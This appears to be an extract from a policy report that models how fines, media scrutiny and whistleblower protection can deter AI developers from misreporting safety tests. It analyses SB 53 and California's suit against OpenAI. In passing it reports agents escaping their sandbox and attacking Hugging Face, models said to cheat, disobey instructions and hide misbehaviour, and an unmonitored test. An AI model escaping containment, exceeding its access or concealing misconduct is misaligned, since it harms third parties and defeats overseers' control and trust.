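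Three papers model what happens when users or the media can pay to investigate. In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), users do their own checking. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), users can pay for good journalism. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), the media decide whether an investigation is worth the cost. All three assume that people copy whoever is doing better. The papers share many authors with each other and with *Trust AI Regulation?*, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

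| Who bears the cost of scrutiny | What they stand to gain | Cost at which scrutiny can last | Cost at which it collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators (Alalawi and colleagues) | Funding of 4 for each adoption | 0.5, if users judge regulators | 5 |
| Users who check for themselves (Bashir and colleagues) | 4 from a safe system | Low; at 0.5 it comes and goes | 1 |
| Users who pay for good journalism (Correia da Fonseca and colleagues) | 0.4 from a safe system | Up to about 0.35 | Above about 0.35 |
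| The media (Balabanova and colleagues) | A better reputation | 0.5, if enough users listen | 5, unless the reward is very large |

Bashir and colleagues let each user deal with the same developer ten times. Making a system safe costs the developer 0.5 a round, and an unsafe system harms its user by 0.8. A user who checks every time drops an unsafe developer after the first round, so that developer earns an average of 0.39 a round, compared with 3.5 for a safe one. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round from a user who never checks. Developers therefore earn more by being unsafe once about 89 per cent of users never check and the rest always do.

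When checking costs little, enough users keep checking and developers stay safe. At a checking cost of 0.5, users check less when developers are safe, developers then cut corners, and users start checking again. At a cost of 1, users who adopt AI without checking become dominant first, developers exploit them, and eventually hardly anybody adopts AI. At that cost, someone who checks every time loses 1.08 a round on an unsafe system, while someone who adopts without checking loses 0.8. These results assume a fine of only 0.1 for unsafe developers. If the fine exceeds the cost of safety, developers can stay safe even when users do not check.

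In the model by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, good journalism is right about a developer nine times in ten, while bad journalism is free and right only half the time. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Even if every product were safe, a user who followed good journalism would gain only 0.36 on average, because one report in ten would be wrong. This is why cooperation breaks down when good journalism costs more than about 0.35. It also breaks down if safety costs developers more than about 0.25.

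Good journalism can also lose its readers by making developers safer. If reading it costs 0.1, users do better to adopt everything without reading once more than about 82 per cent of developers are safe. Unsafe developers then return, and users start reading again. Whether this cycle continues depends on the starting point. In one example, it continued when half of developers were safe at the start, but when only 45 per cent were, all of them became unsafe and users stopped adopting AI. Of more than a million starting points, 38.6 per cent ended this way. The collapse was less permanent in simulations where people occasionally tried a new strategy at random.

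Balabanova and colleagues model media outlets as having their own incentives. An outlet that investigates is always right, while one that guesses is right half the time and loses 1 in reputation when it is wrong. If a correct report earns 1, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile only when more than half of users follow the outlet's advice. If the investigation costs 5, a correct report must earn more than 9 to make it worthwhile, even if every user follows the advice.

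These models probably make public scrutiny look easier than it is for dangerous capabilities. They assume that a bad system harms the person who uses it, so users gain by checking. But the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the AI system that carried it out, and a customer who cared only about the product would not pay anything to find out whether it could help an attacker. Paying for an investigation also doesn't guarantee an answer, since a newspaper could spend a year investigating a test that left no public traces and still learn nothing.

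It also matters whom the media investigate. In the model by Balabanova and colleagues, accurate reporting about developers can make them act safely without a regulator, but regulators then stop enforcing the rules, so nobody enforces them if the reporting stops. Reporting about regulators gives them a reason to keep enforcing the rules, because users stop trusting those that don't. But journalists need to see what regulators do. To report that California's office had ignored its quarterly summaries, or that the White House had let a model through without scrutiny, they would need some public record of what each had received and what it did next.

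## Penalties for false statements and protection for employees who report them

A larger fine does not reduce lying if the regulator checks reports only when a check seems worth its cost, because the regulator responds by checking less often. If the law fixes the rate of checks in advance, a large enough fine can deter a developer from lying. The size needed depends mainly on how many reports the regulator checks.

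### How large the fine has to be

Suppose clearance is worth *V* to a developer, the regulator checks a share *p* of favourable reports, and each check detects a lie with probability *d*. A lie then comes to light with probability *dp*. A developer with a dangerous model gains *V* if its lie works. If a check exposes the lie, the developer loses its clearance and pays a fine, *F*. Honest reporting gains it nothing, so lying does not pay if:

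(1 − *dp*) × *V* ≤ *dp* × *F*

The fine must therefore be at least:

*V*/(*dp*) − *V*

In the earlier example, clearance is worth 100 and a check detects nine lies in ten. If the regulator checks 20 per cent of favourable reports, it exposes 18 per cent of lies and needs a fine of about 456 to deter lying. If it checks 5 per cent, it needs a fine of about 2,122. If it checks every report, a fine of just over 11 is enough.

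*F* includes all the developer's other losses from exposure, such as lost customers, so the legal fine can be somewhat smaller. But the formula assumes that a liar loses the whole value of its clearance. If the regulator discovers the lie a year after the release, the developer may already have earned most of that value. If the developer keeps everything it earned, the fine has to be *V*/(*dp*), or about 556 when the regulator checks 20 per cent of reports.

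Checking rarely and imposing larger fines would save the regulator money, but it is harder on honest companies if checks sometimes go wrong. Suppose a check wrongly flags one honest report in 100. If the regulator checks 20 per cent of reports, an honest developer has a one-in-500 chance of losing 556, counting the fine and the lost clearance. If it checks 5 per cent, the developer has a one-in-2,000 chance of losing 2,222. The average loss is about 1.1 in both cases, but losing 22 times the value of a product could bankrupt a company. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so beyond some point a larger fine does not deter it further.

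### What the maximum fines could deter

California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could have to pay €300 million.

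Rearranging the formula shows that a fine can deter lying when the gain is at most *F* × *dp*/(1 − *dp*). The table assumes that checks detect 90% of lies and that an exposed liar loses its gain and pays the maximum fine once.

| Maximum fine | 5% of reports checked | 20% checked | Every report checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million | $47,000 | $220,000 | $9 million |
| New York, later violations: $3 million | $141,000 | $659,000 | $27 million |
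| EU, for a turnover of €10 billion: €300 million | €14 million | €66 million | €2.7 billion |

California's fines apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A lie that kept the smallest of these companies from losing a week's revenue would be worth about $9.6 million to it. A single fine could not deter that lie even if the state checked every report.

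California's actual deterrent is weaker still, because the state does not license models and a developer that lied would not automatically lose the right to sell its product. If the developer kept its gain, one fine could deter only lies worth up to $900,000, even if every report were checked. A court might find several violations in one set of documents, but the penalty section has no rule for counting them. If only 20 per cent of reports were checked, deterring a lie worth $100 million would take 556 maximum fines.

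The EU's fines are large enough to matter to the biggest developers, but only if the European Commission checks often. If it checks 5 per cent of the time, the fine in the table deters only lies that would gain a developer up to about half a day's turnover. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market, which could cost the developer much more than the fine.

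### California's ban on false statements

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out two bans in SB 53. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The first ban covers companies below the $500 million revenue threshold, but the law's penalty section fines only those above it, so a smaller developer could break the law by lying about catastrophic risk without facing this fine. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine, so a customer or watchdog group that found a false statement would have to persuade the state to act.

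The bans do not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A developer could hardly claim good faith if it had seen the logs in the fictional case, where the model broke into a practice network in three of 40 attempts, and reported no successes. The exception matters more if the developer ran a weak test, saw 40 failures and announced that the model could not break into networks. It might sincerely believe this, so the case would depend on whether the belief was reasonable. Without an accepted standard for elicitation, the state would struggle to prove that competent testers would have tried harder.

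Dishonest developers could also use the exception as a defence. If that defence succeeded for half of the lies that checks exposed, the fine needed at a 20 per cent checking rate would rise from 456 to about 1,011.

While considering the bill, legislators added the exception and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists both among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns, along with the removal of mandatory audits. Each change weakens a different part of the formula. Removing audits reduces the number of checks, the exception makes a lie harder to prove, and the lower cap reduces what a liar pays. Even the old cap would have been too low for the largest companies. With checks on 20 per cent of reports, it would have deterred only lies worth up to about $2.2 million.

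### Whether penalties make companies say less

A law that punishes false statements but not silence gives companies a reason to say less. Suppose a developer could gain customer trust worth 2 by publishing a detailed, honest account of a test, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a court would wrongly find the account misleading and impose a fine of 456. The expected fine is about 4.6, so the developer leaves out the details. With a fine of 2,122, it would leave out anything worth less than about 21. Raising fines to make up for rare checks could therefore reduce honest disclosure as well as lying.

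SB 53 partly addresses this objection by making some reports mandatory. A large developer faces the same maximum fine for publishing no summary of its risk assessments for a new model as for publishing a false one.

But a developer can still disclose very little. The law requires summaries but doesn't specify which figures they must contain, and it encourages fuller disclosure without requiring it. Each extra figure adds some legal risk. Developers below the revenue threshold need to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The incident rules also have gaps. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

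Companies have a similar reason to promise less. A large developer can face a fine for breaking its own safety framework, so a vague framework carries less legal risk than a strict one. The developer can also weaken a promise, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

The good-faith exception weakens deterrence by helping some liars escape, but it also protects a developer that volunteers an honest result and later turns out to be wrong. The EU treats omissions differently. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that gives incomplete information in reply to a formal request, but it first has to know what to ask for.

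The objection is therefore a better argument for specifying what a report must contain than for keeping fines low. If developers had to state the number of attempts, the number of successes, the tools and the danger threshold, one that wanted to hide the three successes would have to leave a visible gap or publish a false number, and either would be easier to prove than a misleading summary.

### California's case against OpenAI

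On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over cyberattacks that OpenAI's models carried out on their own. No court has ruled on the allegations.

California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta's office says OpenAI claimed to run its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' systems. The Associated Press reports that the complaint also alleges more broadly that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive because it has built models that cheat,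 disobey instructions and try to hide their misbehaviour.

OpenAI disclosed in its August report that it had not run its reasoning monitor on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, which gives the state some support on oversight. But the outcome may depend on the exact wording of each assurance and on what OpenAI knew when it gave it. "Strict controls" is vague, and a company can have many controls that all miss the same problem.

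The state's first claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its second alleges a public nuisance, meaning harm to a community or a considerable number of people (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026)). Neither is made directly under SB 53. One advantage of the Unfair Competition Law is that it is broader, because SB 53's first ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk and might not cover a false assurance about ordinary hacking.

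The state wants a court order requiring safer development and testing, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. It names two OpenAI entities as defendants and allows for up to 100 more. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If the court counted 80 violations by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted each misled customer as a violation by each entity, 100,000 customers would bring the penalties to $500 million.

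The state also asks for disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up any profits the court finds it gained through misconduct. This could matter more than the penalties. In the formula for fines, taking away a liar's gain has the same effect as cancelling its clearance, so the fine can be smaller.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, points to the technical and independent reports it published after the attack, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for disclosing incidents. The complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI denies stonewalling, says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times, and says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow,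 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state points to an agent that hacked an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

The suit may inform the public even if the state loses. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery, when each side can demand the other's records, could produce a fuller account of what happened. OpenAI would then have to answer detailed questions that Bonta's office says the company has avoided. But Myrow says a settlement before trial could prevent this. Litigation is also a slow and expensive way to check a statement, and it usually starts only after something has gone visibly wrong.

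### Why employees can check cheaply

Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Employees are especially useful because they may already know whether a report is false. The tester who ran the 40 attempts has seen the logs and understands them, while a regulator would need access, time and expertise to learn the same thing.

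Employees may also know things that no log contains. A tester could report that a manager told the team to leave out the best attack tools, or that the company cancelled a test after an alarming trial run. This evidence could defeat a claim of good faith, because good faith depends on what the company believed when it made the statement.

Even a small chance that each employee will speak can greatly reduce the fine needed to deter a false report. Suppose ten people know that a report is false, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of proving it to the regulator. The chance that at least one does is then 40 per cent. If the regulator also checks 5 per cent of reports, it discovers a lie about 43 per cent of the time, and the fine needed falls from 2,122 to about 134.

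A tip from an employee without documents is only cheap talk, but it can still help the regulator decide where to look. In the earlier inspection game, a regulator that bore a twentieth of the harm never checked, because a check cost 5 and was worth at most 2.7. If a credible tip raised the probability that a report was false to 60 per cent, a check would be worth 5.4, and the regulator would have a reason to make it.

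However, the employee takes a personal risk, and the benefit goes mostly to other people. Someone who loses a job at one of the few leading developers may struggle to find similar work elsewhere. The regulator can get the information easily only if employees can pass it on without putting their careers at too much risk.

### What the law protects

SB 53 protects "covered employees". Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) defines them as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition probably includes the tester in the fictional case but may exclude a product engineer who happened to see the logs. Legislators removed contractors from the bill.

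Employers may not punish covered employees for certain disclosures or use a contract to prevent those disclosures. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. According to FindLaw's text of the statute, the protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who supervise the employee or can investigate the problem. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators. This gap is important because two of the employees OpenAI dismissed in October believed the real reason was their communication with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

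If the developer falsely reported no successes in 40 attempts, the tester could probably go to the Attorney General under this law. The tester would be in a weaker position if the company kept the model for internal use and told the public nothing. That may not violate SB 53, and three successes on a practice network may not show a specific danger of mass death.

An older Californian law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees generally when they report a suspected violation of law to public bodies, so it could help the product engineer report a false statement. SB 53 mainly adds protection for covered employees who report a serious danger, even if that danger may be legal. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) described federal proposals as stalled in January 2026.

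Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. The channel could help with honest mistakes or with a manager who hid a result from senior staff. It is less useful if senior staff ordered the false report, or if only three people had access to the logs, which would make it easy to guess who had complained.

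Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue or start an administrative case. But according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), the employee can win only injunctions and attorneys' fees. A court could order the company to stop retaliating, but the law would not make it pay for years of damage to the employee's career. The law also does little about retaliation that is hard to prove, such as a bad reference or a missed promotion.

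### When an investigation identifies the complainant

If a regulator investigates every complaint but never investigates without one, it can silence the employees it means to encourage. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) shows why. A company under investigation knows that somebody complained, so it can warn its staff in advance that it will retaliate if an investigation ever begins. If the threat works, nobody complains and the company never has to carry it out.

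In one of their numerical examples, a company gains 5 from wrongdoing and loses 10 if the regulator investigates. An employee who knows about the wrongdoing gains 4 from an investigation if they reported it, or 1 if they stayed silent. The company can punish the employee, but it loses 20 for each unit of harm it inflicts. If the regulator investigates only after complaints, the company can keep the employee quiet by threatening slightly more than 4 units of harm, and it loses nothing by doing so.

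Now suppose the regulator investigates half of the companies that employees complain about and 5.2 per cent of the rest. If the regulator investigates a company that has silenced its employee, the company loses 10 from the investigation and about 87 more from carrying out its threat, which it must do without knowing whether the employee complained. This happens 5.2 per cent of the time, so the company loses slightly more than 5 on average. If the company lets the employee complain, the regulator investigates half the time, and the company loses 5 on average. The company therefore gains nothing from wrongdoing in either case.

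If the regulator investigated every complaint but still investigated only 5.2 per cent of the other companies, wrongdoing would become profitable again. An investigation would be a clearer sign that the employee had complained, so a slightly milder threat would keep the employee quiet. The average cost of silencing the employee would fall to about 4.85, less than the gain of 5. The regulator could prevent this by investigating about 5.4 per cent of the other companies.

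The random checks that deter lying can also protect employees who complain, because they make it harder for a company to tell whether a complaint prompted an investigation. Suppose employees complain about 3 per cent of reports and the regulator investigates every complaint. If it also checks 1 per cent of the other reports at random, a company under investigation can be about 76 per cent sure that somebody complained. If it checks 20 per cent of them, the company can be only about 13 per cent sure. Inspectors could still reveal the complaint by asking first for the log named in it, so they would do better to request the same set of records at every visit.

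California has no fixed rate of random checks under SB 53, so a company that received an unexpected question from the state could reasonably suspect an employee of reporting it. Someone who answers Bonta's public appeal about OpenAI has more protection from that suspicion, because the state had already opened its investigation.

Evidence from British accounting is consistent with the theory. Until 2004, the regulator that reviewed companies' accounts investigated only after a complaint. It then began reviewing a significant number of companies each year even without a complaint. Complaints rose from an average of four a year to 50. A company's auditor may have felt safer complaining once an investigation no longer proved that somebody had reported the company. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the case suggestive and accept that it has other explanations.

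*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence from a field experiment, a telephone survey of 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. For a randomly chosen group of workers, the survey automatically recorded a share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. A recorded complaint in this group therefore did not prove that the worker had accused a manager. The researchers knew how often the survey recorded complaints automatically, so they could still estimate how many workers had really meant to complain.

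Reports of physical harassment rose by 290 per cent from a rate of 1.5 per cent, and reports of sexual harassment rose by 271 per cent from 1.8 per cent. Neither spending more time building trust nor leaving out which team a worker belonged to had a significant effect on its own. Victims were often the only people harassed on their teams, so requiring two complaints before an investigation would have missed most cases. An AI regulator should also be wary of such a rule when only one tester may have seen a result.

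These effects may differ in size at AI companies, because the workers were reporting their own mistreatment and not a false claim about a product. AI staff might also want to hand over documents that only a few people could have copied, and random complaints would not hide who supplied them. The method is better suited to a regular confidential survey of safety staff about whether their company has misreported a test.

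Making complaints safer can also protect people who make false ones. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore warn against treating the number of complaints as a measure of wrongdoing. There may be few complaints because companies are honest or because their employees are afraid to complain. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about reports from covered employees, and a low total could have either cause.

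Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose changing the rate of investigations to learn more about companies' wrongdoing. Suppose a regulator investigates 40 per cent of companies with complaints and 4 per cent of the others, then doubles both rates. An investigation is still as strong a sign of a complaint as before, so employees' willingness to speak should change only if the companies' conduct has changed. If the share of companies with complaints falls from 30 to 18 per cent, at least 12 per cent of all companies have stopped their wrongdoing. The method needs many companies, and there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so a change of one or two complaints among them could be chance.
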